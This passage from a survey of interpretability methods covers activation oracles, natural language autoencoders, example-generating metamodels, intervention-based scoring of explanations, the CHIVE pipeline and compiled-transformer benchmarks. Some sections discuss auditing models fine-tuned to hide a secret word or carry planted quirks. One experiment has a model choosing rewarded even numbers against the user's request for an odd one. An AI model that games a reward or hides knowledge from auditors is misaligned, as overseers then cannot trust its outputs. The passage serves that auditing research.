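Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a subject model to answer questions about its activations. The prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each vector v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

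h + |h| × v / |v|

The scaling discards the length of v. An oracle can therefore take an SAE feature or the difference between two activations as easily as an ordinary activation, but it gets no information from v about how strongly a direction is present.

The training data has three parts. The first contains questions about the instructions a chat model received, such as what tone it should adopt. The second contains yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets. In the third, the oracle receives the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Training on about a million examples took ten GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

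Nearly all of these answers depend only on the text, so getting them right doesn't show that an oracle can read anything else. For a harder test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle had been trained only on the original model's activations. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But on one of their three secret-keeping tasks, a method that only prompts the model did better than the oracle.

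Oracles often answer when they have little evidence. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked for each secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items passed the filter. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, also found that agreement between samples was the best guide to whether a free-text answer was correct, while an oracle's stated numerical confidence gave no useful signal. However, agreement can't expose a consistent bias, because an oracle that always defaults to the same guess will produce matching samples even when the guess is wrong.

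An oracle's measured performance also depends on the metric. Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, meaning agreement meant to please the user, one had an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. But its preference for "Yes" was usually stronger when "Yes" was correct, so its AUROC was 0.83.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's training needs questions with known answers, and an audit with an oracle needs someone who knows what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed both requirements. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models derived from the subject model. The verbaliser takes an activation h in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor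 R reads only z and tries to recover h. Both learn to minimise the average squared error:

L = E|h − R(z)|²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the mean activation:

FVE = 1 − L / E|h − h̄|²

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through its choice of words. In the open-model version, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

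This loss does not require z to be readable. Verbalisers that started as plain copies of the subject model wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty for departing from the warm-start style helped keep the text readable.

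Most of the information in the explanations seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code developed by the two models, because paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

The explanations can reveal things that nobody would have thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Explanations from well before the reply described the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

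### What a good reconstruction proves

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text can still be wrong about what the activation represents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such errors, which they call confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, the reconstruction error rose more, on average, for true claims than for false ones. But false claims related to the topic also helped reconstruction,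 presumably because even the wrong Korean chronicle points the reconstructor towards Korean history. The pattern was too noisy to check single claims.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' assertions. Yet a judge that saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. In an example from one of the researchers' own NLAs, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the text was about to give someone's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". An unsupported claim can also be right about the model, for example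 if it describes a word the model is about to write, so the 76% to 93% figures aren't error rates for claims about the model's internal state.

It is unclear whether training makes the problem worse. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

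Reconstruction can fail to reward a true and informative statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the remaining two are opposites, so a guess of (1, 0) has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the explanation, the best possible average among guesses of length 1 is also 2, so the verbaliser gains nothing by writing "horizontal". An alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards text that helps a model remove noise from the activation, and ruling out possibilities does help with that task. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported claims.

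A single claim in an explanation matters little to the reconstruction. The clearest evidence is a test in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), which used the reconstructor to judge which of two explanations better matched a real activation. The activation's own explanation matched better than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than copies of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is not clearly better than guessing. The test covered one NLA and 35 altered explanations, and it assumed that the original was true. If the replaced claim was already false, the test compared one false claim with another, which would pull the result towards 50%.

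Researchers can run a similar check on a single claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls a claim grounded if reversing it, and nothing else, makes the reconstruction worse. Changing anything else at the same time can make the claim look several times more grounded than it is. A grounded claim can still be false, as with the Korean chronicle. If the reconstructor doesn't use a claim, that claim is ungrounded even if it is true.

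Rewarding accuracy directly also helps. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage of training in which a judge model rewarded claims that the text supported and penalised false ones. This made claims about the text considerably more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout a long training run, the explanations became vague and hedged. The judge can't check claims about the model's plans or beliefs, so it's uncertain whether those improve as well.

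### Editing an explanation to steer the model

Claims about plans need a different test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the outputs gave a direction Δ, which they added to the model's activation at the line break.

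The steering worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other completions were incoherent. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, which is closer to whole-state patching, didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same method consistently changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning.

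The edited text in this test contains the word "mouse", so Δ might simply promote that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt showed that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, but the model gave them more often than it did when steered with a random vector.

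Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, that the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The weaker reading seems safer. The experiment usefully shows that the edited words correspond to a direction with the expected effect, but the vector could produce that effect by changing a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. The test also provides little evidence about the rest of the explanation, because whatever the two versions share largely cancels in the subtraction.

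### Writing text that activates a direction

A third kind of reader gives examples instead of a description. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM), which takes a direction v and writes text x that should activate it. The score is the highest cosine similarity between v and the subject model's activation at any token of x:

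s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

Training starts with pairs of directions and known text, including SAE features with the corpus excerpts that activate them most. Reinforcement learning then raises the score directly. The score comes from the frozen subject model, so the method needs no labels or learned reconstructor, and anyone can check an example by running it through the subject model once.

The check shows that the text activates the direction, but not which property of the text is responsible, what else would activate the direction, or whether the model uses it.

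Cosine similarity also differs from activation strength. For d = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 and a cosine of 0.89. The activation (6, −1) has a larger projection, 2.8, but a cosine of only 0.46, because most of it lies outside d. The score therefore favours text whose activation lies mostly along the direction, and may exclude ordinary sentences that activate the direction more strongly.

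De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained one MAEM, for layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B. To test it on directions with a known meaning, they built steering vectors for 334 AxBench concepts from differences of means and trained vectors for 119 behaviours. The MAEM had not been trained on any of these vectors. For each vector, a judge model read eight texts and had to pick the matching concept from ten candidates, so guessing would succeed about 10% of the time.

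| Source of the eight texts | AxBench concepts | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Search of a 10-million-token corpus | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Subject model steered with the vector | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Untrained copy of the model, given the vector | 19.5% | 13.2% |

The MAEM and the NLA did about equally well, though the MAEM's texts were only a quarter as long. Both did far better than corpus search. A larger corpus would narrow the gap, but perhaps slowly, since each doubling of the corpus raised the cosine by only about 0.025 in a separate test on activations from ordinary text. Choosing from ten options is much easier than describing a direction correctly from scratch.

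The MAEM was less useful for concepts that a text implies without stating. One prompt was a question about which state's flag shows the large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair", where the implied concept is "bear". On 92 such prompts, the NLA's explanations named the implied concept 81.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the MAEM's examples.

The MAEM generated eight examples for each of 512 SAE features that weren't in its training data. For 89% of the features, at least one example activated the feature, and for about 30%, the best example activated the feature more strongly than anything in the corpus. After 64 attempts, 6.5% of the features were still inactive. The failures were mostly features that are rare or depend on position. The MAEM failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables, but on only 0.1% of those related to topics.

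Stronger activation didn't lead to better descriptions. When an explainer model wrote descriptions from the MAEM's examples, a judge using them recognised only 38% of the held-out excerpts that activated the feature, compared with 71% when the descriptions were based on corpus text. The descriptions from generated examples were better at ruling out inactive text, so they were accurate but too narrow, like those that Paulo and colleagues obtained from only the top excerpts. De Schamphelaere and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the examples, since the objective rewards only the single best text. But choosing more varied examples from those the MAEM had written didn't close the gap.

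### The subject model's knowledge or the reader's

The reader is itself a language model with its own knowledge. If it correctly answers that a certain athlete plays tennis, it may have extracted that fact from the activation, or it may have extracted the athlete's name and supplied the sport from its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask whether readers ever report privileged information, which they define as information accessible from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

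One study tested latent interpretation tuning (LIT), the question-answering method that activation oracles extend, on benchmarks from earlier papers and compared it with two controls. In the first, an ordinary copy of the model received the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, this control and LIT both averaged 64%. With Ministral-8B, the control averaged 68% and LIT 61%. In the second control, one model learned to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and another answered the question from the reconstruction. This matched LIT on most of the six tasks. These results don't prove that LIT works by reconstructing the text, but they mean that success on these benchmarks is no evidence of privileged information, which is information about the model that isn't in the input text.

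Li and colleagues then trained subject models on facts about invented people, so that the correct answers existed only in those models. LIT identified a person's country of origin 72% of the time when the facts fitted stereotypes about people's names, but only 3% of the time when the facts were shuffled among the people. In the shuffled case, LIT's answers fitted the stereotypes better than they fitted the facts the subject model had learned. With invented countries, foods and games, LIT never gave a correct answer.

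The scores could also be low because the activations didn't contain the facts in a usable form. The results of the reverse experiment, in which Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the reader instead of the subject model, are harder to explain away. Depending on the question, LIT gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, though the subject model hadn't been trained on these facts. Guessing may account for some of this, since the reader's training data had at most ten possible answers per question, but it probably doesn't account for scores near 45%.

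Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test. Their full training raised accuracy from about 5% to 14% in open models, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. They also found signs that the facts were hard to read from the activations. Their subject models answered over 80% of open questions correctly when asked directly, but were close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Better-trained readers can therefore recover some private knowledge, though in the open models they still miss most of it.

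*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It ran the same user message through three models with different secret words and read their activations with one unchanged verbaliser. The verbaliser named each model's own word at 12% to 25% of the positions in that message. Since the message and the verbaliser were the same in every run, the differences in output must have come from the activations.

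Bazzani and Mossing found a case where reading activations works better than asking the model. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of a few activations than when it read the text itself. This meets the definition of privileged information, at least for these prompts, but it doesn't show where the inference took place. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained the clues, and the verbaliser, a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, might have worked out some of the answers itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer more than the activation encodes.

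Other controls target one explanation at a time. To make text reconstruction less useful, Bauer and colleagues had a model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) checks whether a reader has just learned the answer by giving the secret-word model unrelated prompts such as "What is 15 times 27?" The word should play no role there, so a reader that still names it is probably guessing or repeating something from its training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses two models as the reader. One turns the activation into text without seeing the question, and the other answers from that text alone, so an auditor can see what the answer was based on.

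Using a reader from another model family would also help, because its knowledge would differ from the subject model's. But when Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored at most 20% on tasks where a Llama-based reader scored 41% to 84%. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) has since made reading across model families practical by training a separate adapter for each subject model and sharing the rest of the reader between them. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a model's advantage at reading its own activations is not evidence of self-knowledge, since a copy of the subject model already works in the same representational space.

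Patching provides a control of this kind for the running hypothesis. We could patch along d from "key" into "keys" without changing the input text, then ask a reader whether the subject is singular or plural. If the reader's answer switched from "plural" to "singular", but not after equally large changes along random directions, its answer would depend on d.

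## Scoring explanations by the interventions they predict

A reader model can suggest what a direction represents, but someone still has to check the suggestion. One general check treats an explanation as a source of predictions, whoever or whatever wrote it. A predictor, usually a language model, receives the explanation and a description of an intervention whose outcome it hasn't seen, and predicts what will happen. The researcher runs the intervention and marks the prediction right or wrong. The same predictor also tries without the explanation, and the score is the difference:

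uplift = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Scoring an explanation by the interventions it predicts extends simulation scoring from activations to effects. Even in ablation scoring, the simulator predicted only activations. Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring also concerns effects, but its scorer sees the steered text before judging the description. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) proposes a related measure, the intervention success rate, which checks, for example, whether raising a feature labelled "references to Paris" produces more references to Paris. Both methods test only whether increasing a feature produces more of what its label names. Predictions about patches can also cover what should stay the same.

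### Four patches for the plural hypothesis

Suppose the explanation is that d encodes whether the subject is plural. Each test below patches the activation along d at one token, using the value from the matching token in the source input.

| Base input | Source input | Token patched | Prediction from the hypothesis | Source's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys near the cabinet | The key near the cabinet | keys | is | is |
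| The dog near the fence | The cats near the fence | dog | are | are |
| The keys near the cabinet upstairs | The key near the cabinets upstairs | cabinet | are | is |
| The keys are made of | The shirt is made of | keys | metal | cotton |

The patch at "cabinet" shouldn't change the verb, because the cabinet isn't the subject. The last patch tests an unrelated attribute, since making the keys singular shouldn't change what they are made of.

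If the hypothesis is true, a predictor that applies it correctly predicts all four results. Without the hypothesis, it could get two right by assuming that every patch produces the source's answer, or the other two by assuming that patches change nothing. The uplift over either rule is 50 percentage points. But if the test contained only the first two patches, the first rule would also be right every time, and a true explanation would have no uplift.

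### Counterfactual simulatability

The intervention can also be a change to the input. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked whether an explanation of one answer helps people predict a model's answers to related questions, a property they call counterfactual simulatability. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca, and explained that people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it wasn't hard to find.

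Precision here is the share of new questions on which the model gave the answer that people inferred from its explanation, excluding questions the explanation didn't settle. Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. When a model had to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure does detect bad explanations. However, precision didn't correlate with how plausible people found an explanation.

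A precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation helped, since people might have guessed many of the answers anyway. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore use two phases, one without the explanation and one with it.

### Leaks and easy baselines

An explanation can raise the score just by revealing the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) tests for this by checking whether a predictor can name the output from the explanation alone. It then calculates the uplift separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, and gives the two figures equal weight. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) points out that this adjustment can fail when leaks are very common. In one dataset, about 97% of human explanations leaked, so in a sample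 of 100, half of the score would depend on about three explanations. Testing on new inputs, as Chen and colleagues do, makes it harder for an explanation to contain the answer.

The predictor may also solve the task itself and ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a predictor that always chose the correct class would score 0.5. Predictors that saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which means they shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations usually added little. For the class "dentist", one method's explanation listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", and another's listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the class. Both methods scored 0.712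 on the set of occupations that included dentists.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" stops the predictor from solving the task directly, but it creates a new shortcut. An explanation that only linked Class_0 to the word "surgeon" beat every real method, though it contained no information about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline and testing on more inputs that the classifier gets wrong, because knowing the correct answer isn't enough to predict the classifier's output on them.

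For the plural hypothesis, the equivalent baseline is the sentence "the patch produces the source's answer". If that sentence gives as much uplift as the description of d, the test provides no evidence for the description.

### Models that predict their own patches

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainer models to predict the results of patches on factual questions. A typical pair of prompts is "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", each followed by a list of possible answers. They averaged the second prompt's activations at one token over a block of layers and copied the result into every layer of that block during the run on the first prompt. The explainer received the first prompt, the token, the layers and the copied vector. It had to predict whether the patch would change the most likely answer,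 and what the answer would be after the patch.

Most patches leave the answer unchanged, while a few combinations of token and layer always change it. An explainer could score well just by learning these combinations, so the researchers balanced the data to make that shortcut less effective. The table shows how well each explainer predicted the effects of patches in Qwen3-8B, in percent. An exact match requires both parts of the answer to be right.

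| Explainer | Exact match | Changed or unchanged (F1) | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without the copied vector | 59.9 | 76.5 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 |

Qwen predicted its own patches best. Llama also predicted its own patches better than Qwen did, with 48.6% exact matches against Qwen's 41.7%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals.

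Qwen scored higher without the copied vector than Llama did with it, so reading the activation can't account for most of the gap. A simpler explanation may be that a fine-tuned copy of Qwen can predict the answers Qwen tends to give, and that the token and layers provide clues about whether a patch will matter. The untrained model is also a weak baseline. If half of the test patches change nothing, a rule that had access to the model's ordinary answers and always predicted no change would score about 50% on exact match.

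A correct prediction that the answer will change to "Italy" is useful, but it isn't an explanation, because it doesn't identify what information the vector carries or which components use it. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) compares this kind of prediction to a barometer, which helps forecast the weather without describing what produces it. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied how steering one behaviour affects others, using 67 behaviours in three open models. They predicted the direction of these side effects from the model's activations before steering, without a verbal explanation, and did much better than simple baselines. An explanation of a steering direction should therefore have to predict side effects better than this kind of forecast does.

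### Reports that bypass the activation

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, show how a model can report an internal value accurately without reading it. They fine-tuned models to state a single number from their own computation, such as one neuron's activation at one token. On new text, the reports correlated strongly with the real values. But when they overwrote the neuron's value during the run, the correlation between the reports and the new values fell to chance for neurons in late layers, except near the end of the input. The models had apparently inferred the usual value from other signals, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

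They fixed most of the problem by overwriting the value with a random number during part of the training as well, and training the model to report that number. This also made reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. But a model trained on some neurons or layers still couldn't report on others, so the method doesn't yet give models a general ability to read activations.

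A similar test could show how much predictions about patching depend on the copied vector. Li and colleagues train their explainer on the results of interventions, but it may still rely mostly on the prompt. A researcher could keep the prompt, token and layers fixed and replace the vector from "Rome" with one from "Cairo". If this changes the model's answer from "Italy" to "Egypt", the explainer's prediction should change too.

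### CHIVE

The largest test of this kind uses prompt edits instead of patches. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigates its causes. The tools they tested included activation oracles, which all four authors had worked on, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which three of them had worked on.

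The pipeline runs a model 30 times on each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 looks for something odd in the responses. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, though the real range is 2 to 11. Opus then edited the prompt and ran the model again. Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" reduced the error to 1 response in 30, so the original names seem to have misled Gemma.

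Each edit can become a claim that it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The researchers discard the cases in between because sampling noise could determine their label. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from edits that Opus had picked as worth trying.

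A predictor then reads the conversation and estimates the probability that a claim is true. In the tool conditions, it can also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with labelled features. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
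| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, for different numbers of tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

The tools did change the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. This lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%. One true claim was that Gemma had copied the channel name "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter.

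The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included an explicit statement that one caused the other. A judge model found such a statement for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding these hints to the prediction from the conversation alone raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

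### Natural behaviour and hidden quirks

The same kinds of tools have clearly helped auditors find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusual content in the activations. If a model has a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active just before the reply but absent from the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is often in the prompt, among hundreds of other words, and the auditor has to work out which of them matter. Success with planted quirks is therefore weak evidence that a tool can explain natural behaviour.

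Karvonen and colleagues tested one defence of these tools, which is that they suggest hypotheses nobody would have thought of. They used four published cases in which an NLA had revealed a cause, including the Claude model that answered English prompts in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every case and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. So in these cases choosing between hypotheses was harder than thinking of them, though a tool could still help by drawing attention to behaviour that nobody had noticed.

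CHIVE tests explanations of behaviour, such as "the parameter names cause the error", not explanations of the computation between input and output. It also limits predictors to tools that only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering because a predictor that can intervene could almost run the experiment it is supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't show whether patching would help. A fair test might let an investigator patch the model on other prompts, write an explanation, and give only that explanation to the predictor.

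The score also depends on the predictor. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors. Strong predictors already did well from the conversation, and confident but wrong details in the explanations misled them. An uplift figure from a single predictor could therefore overstate or understate how useful the explanations are.

Karvonen and colleagues' results also complicate the case for privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits on themselves and on each other, and neither model predicted itself better than the other did. Li and colleagues had found a large self-prediction advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, predicting what happens when a hint is removed from a multiple-choice question. Qwen's exact-match accuracy about itself was 83.4%, while Llama's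 about Qwen was 58.1%. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or it may take more data to appear on varied tasks.

### Choosing interventions that separate explanations

Random held-out examples can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions about all of them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model whose handling of gender might depend on gender itself or on profession as a proxy. Both explanations fit the original data, so telling them apart requires unfamiliar cases where their predictions differ.

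In the running example, d might encode either grammatical number or the number of objects. These usually agree, but "scissors" is grammatically plural even when there is only one pair. Patching d from "scissors" into "key" should therefore produce "are" if d encodes grammatical number, and "is" if it encodes the number of objects.

Uplift, like IIA, also depends on the mix of interventions. Asiaee defines a fidelity score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and one of interventions, and uplift requires stating both distributions too.

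New kinds of intervention can also show whether an explanation describes the mechanism. Suppose one explainer has learned the results of thousands of patches along d, while another attributes the effect to a particular attention head that reads d at the subject and carries the number to the last token. Both may predict ordinary patches equally well, but the second also predicts that the patch will stop working if the researcher holds the head's output at its value from the base run. If the verb still changes, either another component also carries the number or the second explainer has named the wrong head.

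## Agents that propose and test hypotheses

It takes judgement to choose an intervention that distinguishes between two explanations, and most of the methods described so far leave that choice to a person or a fixed procedure. An interpretability agent, such as the one Parkhamchuk and Payne built to describe SAE features, chooses its own experiments. It repeatedly observes how a component behaves, proposes what the component does, intervenes to test the proposal, and revises the proposal if the result contradicts it. For the plural hypothesis, an agent might notice large projections on d at every plural noun and propose that each of these projections influences the verb. It could then patch along d at "cabinets" in "The key near the cabinets", find the verb unchanged, and narrow the claim to the subject token.

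*FIND* (2023), an early benchmark for such agents by Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues, tests whether an agent can describe an unknown function after querying it with inputs the agent chooses. Language models could form hypotheses and devise experiments to check them, but they couldn't adequately explain many of the functions. The next year, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues presented MAIA, an agent for real networks. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues credit MAIA with showing that an agent can design its own experiments and refine its hypotheses from the results.

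Researchers can grade an agent on FIND because people wrote its functions. The algorithm inside a trained language model comes from training instead, so researchers have built transformers that run an algorithm they chose.

### Transformers with an answer key

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose two kinds of instruction match the two parts of a transformer layer. Elementwise instructions change the value at each position separately, like an MLP, and select-aggregate instructions average the values at selected positions, like an attention head.

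Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The first step sets a variable called is_x to 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and the second averages is_x over all positions up to the current one.

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Output if a patch sets is_x to 1 at "a" | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

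Tracr builds a graph of the program's steps and works out which values each step can produce. It translates each step into an MLP or attention block with hand-designed weights, then arranges the blocks in layers. Each variable gets its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others. The example needs 14 dimensions: 12 for the input and one each for is_x and the fraction. An MLP writes is_x and a later attention head writes the fraction, so anyone can look up what each component does and calculate the effect a patch must have, as in the last row of the table.

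Compiled models are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was also nearly perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. Training had changed how the model encoded each token's target position, so the original program was no longer an exact description to check hypotheses against.

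In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train a new transformer and use patches to control what it learns. They assign each step of the program to one component of the new model. During training, they make the same interchange intervention in the compiled model and the new one, and penalise any difference between their outputs.

That penalty alone does not stop components outside the circuit from affecting the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the assigned unit holds that value, but two spare units, b and c, both hold x, and the output adds b and subtracts c. Every patch of the assigned unit gives the right result because b and c cancel, but patching b alone changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for any change in the output when they patch a component outside the circuit. They trained their main models until both kinds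 of patch gave the right output on 100% of validation examples. The weights of these models are distributed much like those of ordinary transformers.

The answer key has limits. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the circuit affected the output when set to zero instead of patched. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, though researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable. Each model also performs only one small task. The key covers whole heads and MLPs, so it can't be used to check a claim about a direction. The pathways that Liu and Chen planted have the opposite limitation, since each is one known mechanism in a model whose other mechanisms are unknown. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar, and the same seems right for InterpBench.

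### HyVE

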